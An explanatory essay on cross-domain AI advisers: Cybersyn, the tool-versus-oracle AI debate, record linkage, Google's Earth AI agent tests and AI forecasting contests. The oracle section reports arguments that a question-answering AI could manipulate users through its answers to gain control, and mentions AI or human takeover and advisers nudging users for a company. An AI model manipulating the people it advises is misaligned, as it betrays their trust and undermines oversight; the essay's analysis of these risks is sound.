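# Could one AI system advise on decisions in many domains at once, and who would gain influence from it?

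## What would it mean for one AI system to inform decisions in many domains?

Diagnostic programs, automated portfolio services and route planners each advise on one kind of decision. A cross-domain adviser would be a single AI system that informs decisions in several domains, meaning fields with their own data and experts, such as health, transport or defence. In *AI as IA*, a survey of how AI might augment human thinking, Erler and Müller (2025) list virtual assistants, clinical decision support and "robo-advisors" among existing advisers. They describe the abilities these products support as quite narrow, and add that the range might widen. General-purpose chatbots have already widened it, since the same system will answer questions about both drug doses and bus timetables, though it may answer either badly.

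The first question is whether one system can advise well in many domains at once. The second is who would gain influence if it can. Influence means the ability to change what decision-makers decide, and a decision-maker is the person or body with the right to decide, such as a patient, a minister or a city council. The company that trained the system, the department that bought it and the official who types in the questions might each gain influence, possibly at one another's expense.

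### Breadth, joint advice and reach

The phrase "one AI for everything" conflates three properties. A system has breadth if it gives competent answers in many domains. It gives joint advice if it advises on several decisions and accounts for how each affects the others. It has reach if many decision-makers use it.

Suppose a city must choose a district, North or East, for each of three projects: a new tram line, 5,000 new homes and a larger electricity substation. Using invented numbers, the transport department scores the tram at 10 points in East and 8 in North. The housing department scores the homes at 10 in North, where land is cheap, and 8 in East. The energy department scores the substation at 10 in East and 9 in North. If each department picks its own favourite, the tram and the substation go East and the homes go North, for an apparent total of 30. But homes far from the tram need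 roads and parking, and homes far from the substation need new cables. If each mismatch subtracts 6 points, the total drops to 18. Putting everything in East scores 28, the best of the eight possible combinations, even though the housing department prefers North.

A chatbot that one planner uses could have only breadth. It could answer three separate questions as well as the three departments would, but the city would still end up with 18 points because each answer would ignore the other two. A planning program that engineers wrote for this one problem would find the 28-point plan. It would give joint advice, but only one office would use it, and it couldn't answer a question about hospital beds. A traffic-forecasting package that three hundred cities license might have only reach. It couldn't advise on housing or energy, but an error in it, or a change that its maker secretly makes, could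 move tram lines in all three hundred cities.

People can easily mistake evidence of one property for evidence of another. High marks in medical and legal exams are evidence of breadth, but they don't show whether the same system can weigh the value of a hospital against that of a road. A long list of customers is evidence of very little besides reach.

Joint advice also requires a judgement about how much a housing point is worth relative to a transport point, which separate answers can avoid. The 28 depends on treating them as equal. If the housing department's scores counted double, putting everything in North would win by 37 to 36. Whoever sets that weight makes part of the city's decision before the council meets.

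### Models, training, prompts and agents

Current AI advisers are built on a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or figures and produces a prediction or a piece of text. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine which output follows from which input. The developer runs the model on a very large set of examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. In the first, long stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. In later stages, the developer adjusts the model towards answers that people or automated checks rate highly.

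A developer can sell one trained model to thousands of customers, who adapt it without retraining it. The cheapest way to do this is with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the customer gives the model before any user asks a question. For example, a housing ministry might instruct the model to rank sites by cost per home and exclude land the ministry doesn't own. An official who later asks the model for the best site may never see those instructions.

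An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with access to tools. Its output can be a web search, a payment or an email. The result comes back as new input, and the loop continues until the task is done or somebody stops it.

Here, a controller is anyone who can change what the adviser says, decide who may use it, or see users' questions. One system can have several controllers, such as a developer who trains the model, a ministry that writes the system prompt, and a hosting company that keeps the logs. Erler and Müller raise the concern that a company could program its adviser to nudge users towards choices that favour the company or its business partners.

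### Advising, deciding and acting

On paper, these three are easy to separate. The system ranks East first, the council votes, and contractors dig up the road. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of AI, Holden Karnofsky (2012) makes a similar distinction between a "tool", which advises, and an "agent", which acts. A tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data, and then summarises the calculation for a user, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation but then executes the action without a person in between.

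That person helps only by examining the advice. Suppose the system makes 400 recommendations a week about the city's traffic signals, bus schedules and repair crews, and each takes effect unless an official objects within two days. The official keeps the right to decide but has time to examine perhaps twenty of them properly, so nearly all the rest take effect as the system recommended. The same thing can happen without such a rule through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without enough checking. It can also happen through sensible decisions, because checking looks like a waste of time after a year of sound recommendations.

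Calling a system "advisory" in a contract tells us little about its influence on decisions. It is more useful to know how often people overrule the system, how much time and skill that takes, and how much blame they would face if they were wrong. A low rate of overruling is still ambiguous, since people also accept good advice. A single setting can also turn an advisory system into an agent that acts, such as when an official gives it permission to email contractors.

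### Project Cybersyn

Chile's government once tried something like this with one mainframe computer. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development corporation, CORFO, wrote to the British management theorist Stafford Beer for help in running the industries that Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising. In *Project Cybersyn*, the historian of technology Eden Medina describes the four parts of the system that Beer and a Chilean team set out to build: a network of telex machines (teleprinters that exchange typed messages), statistical software, an economic simulator for trying out policies, and an operations room where officials would see the results.

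The project used little data. *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014), the Spanish translation of Medina's 2006 article on the project, describes how engineers visited the factories and picked about five critical variables for each. These could include energy use or raw materials, and the team also tracked the share of workers absent, which it read as a measure of "social unease". Firms sent their figures once a day, although Beer's early reports had described control in real time. The software discarded figures within the normal range, looked for trends in the rest, and raised an alert when a variable moved too far outside that range.

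Beer designed the alerts to protect the factories' freedom. An alert was to go first to the firm's government-appointed manager, who had a set time to fix the trouble before it went to a committee at CORFO. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean software team, remembered a different routine when Medina interviewed him. He said his office processed the firms' figures every afternoon and sent the results to CORFO's control room without notifying the managers. In his account, the same data and computer helped CORFO rather than the factories because the results went to CORFO instead of the managers.

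Cybersyn never gave joint advice on the economy. The simulator stayed experimental, the operations room never went into service, and the government regularly used only the telex network. Economists were already arguing over whether any central system could gather the knowledge needed to plan an economy. But the network alone proved valuable when truck owners went on strike in October 1972. Officials used about 2,000 messages a day to learn which roads were open and where supplies were short. An energy official at CORFO said the network let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers. Some weeks later, a member of the Cybersyn team wrote that the team's power and real influence had grown beyond its wildest fantasies. Flores became minister of economics, and he said this was because of what the network had done.

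That is a single case, reported by people with reasons to think well of their own work, but in it the people who ran an information system gained influence while most of its advisory parts didn't yet work. Opposition critics called Cybersyn a form of government surveillance. Beer warned that an old-style government could take its components out of his design and turn them into "instruments of oppression". The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended both the project and Allende's government before either fear could be properly tested.

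### Oracles and tools

The later debate about question-answering AI began from another fear, that a machine far more capable than people might pursue its own goals. One proposal was to let such a machine only answer questions. The *Oracle AI* reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle". *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

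The oracle design is attractive because it removes the machine's direct means of acting, but its answers can still influence people. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, argued that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through their answers, and that a highly intelligent oracle might be very good at it.

Karnofsky thought this worry rested on the wrong picture. Others had described an oracle as an agent in a box, with goals that its makers hoped to contain. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and has no goal that would give it a reason to trick the driver. He argued that a very capable AI of this kind would be "far more safe" than an agent, and that its users could inspect its reasoning without fearing deliberate deception. He also thought it the natural default, since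 practically all existing software could run that way. The post *Tools versus agents* illustrates the appeal with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person who reads the list can reject the first. This safeguard depends on the reader's ability to tell a terrible plan from a good one, which is easy here but much harder if the plan is a thousand pages on rebuilding a power grid.

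Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute Karnofsky was criticizing, declined to treat tools as a separate kind of system. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) called them "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", which would place them among the systems whose dangers Karnofsky hoped to avoid. In Karnofsky's favor, chatbots since then mostly do wait for a question, as a tool should. But he had expected a program in which a programmer could see separate steps for listing the options and scoring them, and no programmer writes those steps into a language model. Its computation is learned in training and spread over billions of parameters, so it is far harder to inspect than a route planner. Karnofsky had allowed that some paths to advanced AI might rule out a tool mode. Turning a chatbot into an agent also now takes little more than a loop and a set of permissions.

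Most of this argument concerned what the machine might do, and less of it concerned the person asking the questions. Yet if Karnofsky was right that a tool has no aims, all of its usefulness goes to whoever picks the parameter P. He considered the objection that people racing for power would build agents anyway, and he proposed security measures to stop them. That reply doesn't address people who use a tool to seek power and carry out the plans themselves. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky was uneasy about this kind of use, in which people pursue "merely human strategies" with powers that no human could have invented.

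Bostrom was more hopeful in the mailing-list post *Re: Passive AI*, writing that a wise asker could ask questions that made the later steps of AI development safer. An unwise asker might ask dangerous questions, but would presumably otherwise have built a dangerous AI directly. This comparison works for askers who are able to build such an AI, but much less well for a cross-domain adviser on general sale, because most of its customers could never have built one and would gain power they didn't have before.

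How much power is at stake depends partly on how many domains the system covers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Erler and Müller quote, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The book also allows for domain-specific versions, such as a chess computer. If advisers stay specific to their domains, Erler and Müller suggest, people might consult several and balance the answers, as they now do with human experts. They add that another AI, a moral adviser, might help with the balancing. In the city, this adviser would propose how many transport points a housing point is worth. A single system could then handle the most contested part of the decision, even if every domain had its own adviser. The stakes rise with the system's ability. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill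 and Moorhouse (2025) expect superintelligent advisers to help with decisions, but they list takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a danger alongside takeover by the AI.

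## How could one system combine many kinds of data and many decisions?

To advise on a tram line and 5,000 new homes together, an AI system needs data that the transport and housing departments keep separately. Transport has travel-card records and housing has tenancy records, but neither set of records shows which cardholder is which tenant. Satellite photographs and river-gauge readings come in other formats. The system has to combine all of this data before it can estimate how one decision would affect another, and engineers have been doing some of the steps for much longer than others.

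### Matching records

Record linkage means finding the records in different files that refer to the same person, place or firm. It is easy when both files carry the same identity number. Without one, software compares names, birth dates and addresses, which people misspell, change or share. A method from a 1969 paper by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter has become the "gold" standard in national statistical offices, according to *On linkage bias-correction for estimators using iterated bootstraps* (2025).

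The method gives each pair of records a score. For each field, analysts estimate m, the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and u, the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement adds log₂(m/u) to the score. Disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is negative whenever m is larger than u. For example, if birth months agree in 96% of pairs from the same person and 8% of pairs from different people, agreement adds 3.6 points and disagreement subtracts 4.5. Agreement on a surname that only one stranger in a thousand would share adds 9.9 points, because it is much less likely to happen by chance.

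Analysts then set two cut-offs. The software links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends the rest to a clerk. Fellegi and Sunter's rule sets the cut-offs to minimize the number of pairs clerks must examine, given the rates of false and missed links that the office will tolerate. The rule assumes that the fields contain no mistakes, which any typing error violates, and that they are independent of one another. Twins violate the independence assumption because they share a surname, a birth date and often an address, and the score counts each agreement as new evidence.

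Linkage software can join the records of two different people, which is a false link, or fail to join two records of the same person, which is a missed link. According to *FlexRL* (2026), a paper on such software, false links introduce errors into later analysis, while missed links leave a sample that may not represent everyone. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) explains that false links often pull an estimated relationship towards zero. In the simplest case, where each false link joins two people at random, the estimate shrinks in proportion to the share of links that are false. If 30% are false, a true effect of 4 looks like about 2.8.

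Records are often harder to link for Hispanic people and other minorities, partly because software compares names in ways that suit English ones, according to *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (2025). A city that forecasts tram use from linked files could therefore unintentionally undercount riders in some neighbourhoods, and it might not find out. Open-source linkage programs usually don't estimate the share of false links, and any estimate is only as reliable as the linkage model behind it, according to *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025). So although record linkage is established engineering, an adviser may receive a linked table with no error rate.

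### Turning different data into comparable numbers

Linkage software needs fields that both files contain, and a satellite photograph shares no fields with a written damage report. Developers handle such cases with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained network called an encoder produces from an input. Each type of data usually has its own encoder. A photograph, a paragraph, a row of a table or a week of gauge readings can each become a vector, and developers aim for related inputs to have similar vectors even if their formats differ.

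Contrastive training is one way to achieve this. It starts from pairs that belong together, such as photographs and their captions, which is how OpenAI trained its CLIP model. The developer takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity between every photograph and every caption, commonly as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Training then adjusts the encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of all the mismatched ones. For photograph i, the quantity to minimise is

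ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between photograph i and caption j, and the sum runs over all N captions in the batch. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. *Revisiting Deep Audio-Text Retrieval Through the Lens of Transportation* (2024) uses a temperature and cosine similarity in this way for sound clips and captions. *CLAP* (2022), which also pairs sound with text, averages the loss over both directions, so that each clip has to pick out its caption and each caption has to pick out its clip.

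Suppose that, in a batch of two with τ at 0.1, a photograph of a flooded field has a similarity of 0.8 with its own caption and 0.2 with a caption about a motorway. The fraction inside the logarithm is 0.998 and the loss is close to zero, so training changes little. If the motorway caption had scored 0.7, the fraction would drop to 0.73, the loss would rise to 0.31, and training would push the photograph and the motorway caption apart.

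With three types of data, a developer can add up the losses for each pair of types, as *Multimodal Clustering Networks for Self-supervised Learning from Unlabeled Videos* (2021) does for video, sound and text. Ten types would require 45 sets of matched examples, and nobody has a large collection of, for example, soil readings matched with speeches. The ImageBind model needs far fewer sets because its developers paired images with every other type of data, which was enough to bring all the types into one space, as *Performance of Gaussian Mixture Model Classifiers on Embedded Feature Spaces* (2024) describes.

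Embeddings are in wide use, and developers now release vectors for places on Earth as ready-made datasets, according to *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026). A planning office can download them without running the original model. Two inputs get similar vectors because they were associated in the training data, so the distance between a photograph and the word "flood" doesn't measure the cost of a flood or the effect of a new levee. To estimate those, somebody has to train another model on recorded outcomes.

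### What Google's Earth AI gained by combining data

*Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's family of models for imagery, population and environment. Google tested two of them separately and together to measure how much combining them helps. AlphaEarth Foundations condenses satellite images, radar, climate simulations and other data into one vector a year for each 10-metre square of land. Population Dynamics Foundations produces a vector for each region, such as a postal code, from maps, search trends, weather, air quality and anonymised data on how busy places are.

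These two models don't share a vector space. Bell and colleagues matched both sets of vectors to the same US census tracts and gave them to an ordinary prediction method, gradient-boosted decision trees. The tract served as the identity number linking the records. They trained on 80% of counties and tested on the other 20%. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation between places that the predictions account for. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average everywhere scores 0.

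| Targets | AlphaEarth alone | Population Dynamics alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 disaster-risk scores from FEMA, the US emergency agency | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 21 health indicators from the CDC, the US public health agency | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The disaster result is an 11% relative gain over either source alone. A fairer comparison is with the better single source for each risk, such as AlphaEarth for wildfire and Population Dynamics for earthquakes. The better scores in the published results average 0.57, about 0.02 below the average for the combination. The wildfire score was very slightly lower with both sources, and the river flooding score reached only 0.29. Google Research's announcement, *Google Earth AI*, reports a 25% gain for tornado risk from combining the sources, but in the paper that score rises from 0.73 with the better single source to 0.75 with both. FEMA's scores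 are also an index that the agency had already calculated, which makes them easier to predict than next year's actual losses.

Bell and colleagues also had some evidence from real events. Adding weather forecasts to a general forecasting model improved its forecasts of cholera cases in the Democratic Republic of Congo by 32.7%, while adding the population vectors cut regional errors by 5%. Another model, from a project called Bellwether, combined a cyclone forecast with building and population data. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, it predicted 2,575 damaged buildings three days before landfall, and the actual count was 2,496. The team analysed this single storm afterwards and warns against generalising from it.

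In these tests people chose which sources to combine. *Planetary Prediction Engine* (Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2026) automated that choice. A user types a question, and the system searches the web and data catalogues for relevant figures, joins them to the embeddings, tries several kinds of predictive model and writes a report. On the 21 health indicators it reached an R² of 0.77, compared with a baseline of 0.60. Part of that gain may come from an easier test. Bell and colleagues held out whole counties, whereas Ma and colleagues split census tracts at random, so the training data could include tracts adjacent to a test tract.

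The system also forecast where Ebola would spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo between May and July 2026. Each week it listed the ten health zones most at risk among those without cases. Over five weeks, 18 new zones had outbreaks, and the lists had included 15 of them (83%), compared with about 73% for the best published model. With so few zones, the 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 94%, so the difference could be due to chance. Without the embeddings and the full automatic search, the system still listed 14 of the 18.

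### Fetching current data and calling specialist models

A trained model's parameters don't update as conditions change, so an AI adviser needs a way to fetch current data, such as today's river levels. The developer gives the model a list of tools, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each. When the model outputs a correctly formatted request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then continues its work. A tool can also be a specialist model, such as one that forecasts cyclones far better than a language model could.

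Models choose tools less accurately as the number of tools grows. Google's current Geospatial Reasoning Agent deals with this by grouping tools into "skills". The model's input contains only a short description of each skill until the model requests the rest, and large datasets stay outside the input. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent used 62 different tools across the tests.

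They also measured what the tools contribute by running the same Gemini 3.8 Flash model in four set-ups on 76 open-ended problems about hazards, public health, site selection and similar topics. For each problem, three human experts had described how they would do the analysis, without knowing which tools Google's agent had. An AI judge scored each attempt out of 100 against those workflows.

| Set-up | Score |
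|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 |
| With web search, maps and offline code | 3 |
| With Google's geospatial tools | 52 |
| With those tools, a planning stage and further instructions | 63 |

The zero follows from the scoring rules, which gave no credit for answers from memory. The jump from 3 to 52 is more informative, because the model was the same and only its access to data and specialist tools had changed. Planning helped mostly on hazard problems. In a third of its runs on those problems, the agent without a plan began with only web search, and most of those runs never reached any geospatial analysis. On the site-selection problems, which come closest to the city's choice between districts, the agent scored 71 without planning and 66 with it, a difference within the variation between runs. An older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored slightly lower overall with planning than without.

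The judge agreed with human experts only moderately, about as well as the experts agreed with each other. For four problems in the full set, the experts' methods differed too much to merge into one reference. The scores measure whether the agent took sensible steps, not whether its conclusions were right. Slonim and colleagues call the agent's output a "first draft" for experts to review.

Another of their tests, UnivEARTH, suggests some caution about any claim that a system combined data. It has 140 questions that people are supposed to answer by analysing satellite data. In early 2025 the best systems got about 33% right. Gemini 3.8 Flash now gets 94% without satellite data, because the questions come from published NASA articles and the answers are in the text. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a system analysed the images or had learned the articles.

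Tool use is now an ordinary commercial product, and the model's share of the cost is low. Slonim and colleagues put the model's cost at about 20 cents for one of the open-ended problems, not counting the data services. Google's geospatial products are at different stages. In 2026 Dan Meyer, who markets Google's Maps Platform, announced that Street View Insights had been on general release since March, while The Decoder's *Google's new AI tools put film scouting in Street View* listed two new Earth AI imagery models as experimental. The evidence for the planning agent comes from Google's own tests.

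### Coordinating several agents

An alternative design gives each domain its own agent. A coordinating agent splits the question, sends each part to the relevant agent and merges their reports. Google's 2025 version worked partly like this, with "expert" sub-agents for the more complex jobs. On 100 factual and analytical questions, it scored 0.82 out of 1, against 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, maps and code. On the ten questions that crossed domains, it scored 0.98 against 0.38. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the questions focused on what they had designed the agent to do. The 2026 version mainly uses one agent that loads skills as it needs them.

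Other researchers' results support that change. Cemri and colleagues studied seven popular systems for coordinating agents on more than 200 tasks and found that the gains over a single agent were often minimal, according to a summary in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). In one breakdown, about 42% of failures came from poor specifications, such as unclear roles, and about 37% from agents misunderstanding each other or failing to pass on information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites similar work in which single agents with the same tools and documents often did as well as groups of agents for much less money.

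*Silo-Bench* (2026) isolates the effect of dividing information among AI agents. One agent received all the data for a task, then teams received the same data split among their members, who had to communicate. Teams of two lost between 15% and 49% of the single agent's success rate. Teams of fifty lost 80% to 100% on the harder tasks. The comparison assumes that one agent can hold all the data, but a government may have too much data for that, or laws that forbid pooling it. It would then need a team to get an answer, despite these losses.

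Whether several agents do better than one also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 configurations with equal computing budgets. Agents that worked in parallel and communicated with each other did 9.2% better than a single agent at navigating websites, where they could explore separately. On planning tasks, in which each step limits the next, every multi-agent design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Placing a tram line, homes and a substation looks much more like planning than browsing. If a transport agent and a housing agent each choose a site before communicating, they repeat the two departments' mistake.

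### Choosing two sites together

A smaller case shows what joint advice adds. A city must place one transport project and one housing project, each at site A or site B. The transport project scores 6 at A and 5 at B, while the housing project scores 5 at A and 6 at B. Putting both at the same site adds 4 to the combined score, because residents can walk to the station.

| Transport | Housing | Separate scores | Added for sharing | Total |
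|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 6 + 6 | 0 | 12 |
| A | A | 6 + 5 | 4 | 15 |
| B | B | 5 + 6 | 4 | 15 |
| B | A | 5 + 5 | 0 | 10 |

When separate advisers each recommend the best site for their own project, the city gets 12 points. When a joint adviser puts both projects on one site, the city gets 15. The two plans that share a site tie at 15, so the adviser could recommend either. Its tie-breaking rule, which may be a line of code that no councillor has read, would decide which department gets its preferred site.

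A joint adviser picks the transport location x and housing location y with the highest total value, V(x, y). Its options include the pair that separate advisers would pick, so its choice can't be worse. This holds for any number of projects, provided that V is right and the adviser finds the best plan. Software can check four plans instantly, but the number of plans grows very quickly as a city adds projects.

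Suppose the adviser gets the added value wrong. Call the true figure g and the estimate ĝ. Sharing a site is worth 11 + g and splitting the projects is worth 12, so the adviser recommends sharing whenever ĝ is above 1. If ĝ is 4 but g is 0, the city gets 11, one point less than with separate advisers. If the two building sites get in each other's way and g is −3, the same estimate leaves the city with 8. Underestimates do less damage. If the adviser puts g at 0.5 when it is really 4, it recommends splitting, and the city gets 12, the same as with separate advisers.

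Any estimate above 1 leads to the same plan, so the estimate can be fairly inaccurate without changing the decision. False links between the travel-card and tenancy files might shrink an estimate from 4 to 2.8, and the plan would stay the same. More than three-quarters of all links would have to be false before the adviser wrongly split the projects.

Overestimates worry planners more, and cleaner data won't necessarily remove them. People who like trams tend to move near tram stops, so perfectly linked records would show heavy tram use among nearby residents even if building homes there for other people would produce much less. The adviser needs to estimate the effect of building the homes there, and a high R² for predicting who rides now is weak evidence that it can. None of the Earth AI tests measured an effect of this kind.

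Optimisation software has handled joint choices for decades where people could write down the payoffs, as airlines do when they assign crews to flights. No one has tested whether a general AI system can work out the payoffs itself, across domains whose experts measure success differently, and then recommend a plan that turns out better than the separate ones. Google's agent can help gather the evidence for a site, but its published tests didn't require it to put a value on the 4 or follow a city's decision through to the result.

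## How good is AI advice today, and in which domains?

Forecasting contests measure whether a conclusion was right, whereas the tests of Google's planning agent measured whether it took sensible steps. Contestants state how likely an event is before anyone knows the outcome, and the organisers later check their answers. The questions cover many domains, so answering all of them also tests a system's breadth. In 2024 the best AI systems clearly lost these contests to the best people. By late 2026 the two were about level, although the evidence for that is weaker than it appears from the headlines.

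### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. Contests average the scores over many questions because anyone can be lucky on one.

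This rule rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. For an event with a 70% chance, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.95 gives 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5.

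Because of the second term, scores from different question sets aren't directly comparable. Nearly certain events have a low q(1 − q), so everybody scores well on them. ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, therefore adjusts scores for difficulty and converts the adjusted score B into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √B). On this scale, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect, 50 is an uninformed guess and 0 is as wrong as possible.

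### Near parity on ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions about future events, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Software generates half of them from public data series, such as share prices and counts of armed conflict. The other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. In that first comparison, the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than the best language model.

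The claim that AI has caught up comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final number. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

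"Statistically indistinguishable" means a test failed to find a difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google entries the figure was 14% to 16%. The human results rest on one round of questions, so the test could have missed a modest difference. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

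AI systems did best on the questions from data series, where it helps to look up many figures and calculate how often something happens. On a preliminary leaderboard for these questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Such early rankings can fall as more questions resolve. Four Google DeepMind models were above the human median in March 2026, but three had dropped below it by April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). The market questions more often concern one-off events that require judgement, and in July Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those too.

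Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial reason to doubt this result, but its main objection is sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their forecasts. The company also cites randomized trials in which teams beat individuals. The people and the current AI systems also answered different questions, two years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for this statistically, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

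### Are the systems copying the market?

On market questions, ForecastBench gives contestants a price from the source platform, recorded ten days before the forecasts are due. The price is roughly the crowd's probability that the event will happen. An AI system could score quite well by repeating this price. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

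In the forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that, as of August 2026, a contestant who always submitted the given price would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying the price would have.

Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is a little more accurate than the older price contestants saw. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, without which a few entries would appear to beat the market by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each would have done significantly better than the market if tested alone, and Dominus thinks it is fair to judge them that way because other people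 had singled them out beforehand.

Copying market prices doesn't explain away Cassi's tie with the superforecasters, because they saw the prices too. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Relying on prices matters more for advice on questions that usually have no market, such as whether a city's tram will open on time. When ForecastBench runs its own plain models without the market price, their median score falls from 68.1 to 51.5, close to that of an uninformed guess. These models lack the research tools of a full forecasting system, so the best systems could do better without prices.

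The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, for which good market prices exist. According to Good Judgment, the system came to match the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s and the AI system's forecast was below 90% for a time. The cut happened, but the difference between a 100% and a 90% forecast is only 0.01 on the Brier score, so one meeting is little evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement.

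That test was also a backtest, in which the system forecast events whose outcomes were already known. The newspaper took steps to keep the answers from the system, but this is hard because a search tool can return an article written after the event. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept several earlier claims that AI matched superforecasters as conclusive evidence.

### Bots against professional forecasters

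Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with people answering the same questions at the same time. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the platform's contest from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom Metaculus chose for their past accuracy and clear explanations, answered 99 of those questions.

The organisers ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros didn't answer, then made the ten best into a team, so that no bot could get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. The conditions favoured the Pros in some ways, because they had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while each bot had 90 minutes. Neither side could see the other's answers.

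Metaculus scores the bot team on each question as 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome and h is the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero is a draw. If an event happens after the bots gave it 0.72 and the Pros gave it 0.80, the bots score −10.5.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
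| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the gap was about 0.3%, which is well within what chance could produce (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026).

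Individually, four of the ten Pros still finished above every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus warns that luck affects a ranking of many individuals more than a comparison of two teams. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the ten best bots.

The spring questions all resolved between January and May, so the results provide little evidence of how well a bot would forecast the effects of a power station over thirty years.

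### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, in which bots and people compete individually. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, in a field of hundreds, and other AIs came second and fifth, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. The best AI in the spring Cup had come third.

The scores were close enough for the order to change late in the contest. On 20 August, a bot led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588, and then two more bots (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Sixteen days later, a second bot had passed both people. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks the models are close to the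 best people.

The Cup's result may differ from that of the other summer contest, where four people beat every bot, because the human competition was different. Metaculus picked its Pros for their records, while the Cup had a much larger field. With so many people and bots entered, winning the Cup took luck as well as forecasting skill.

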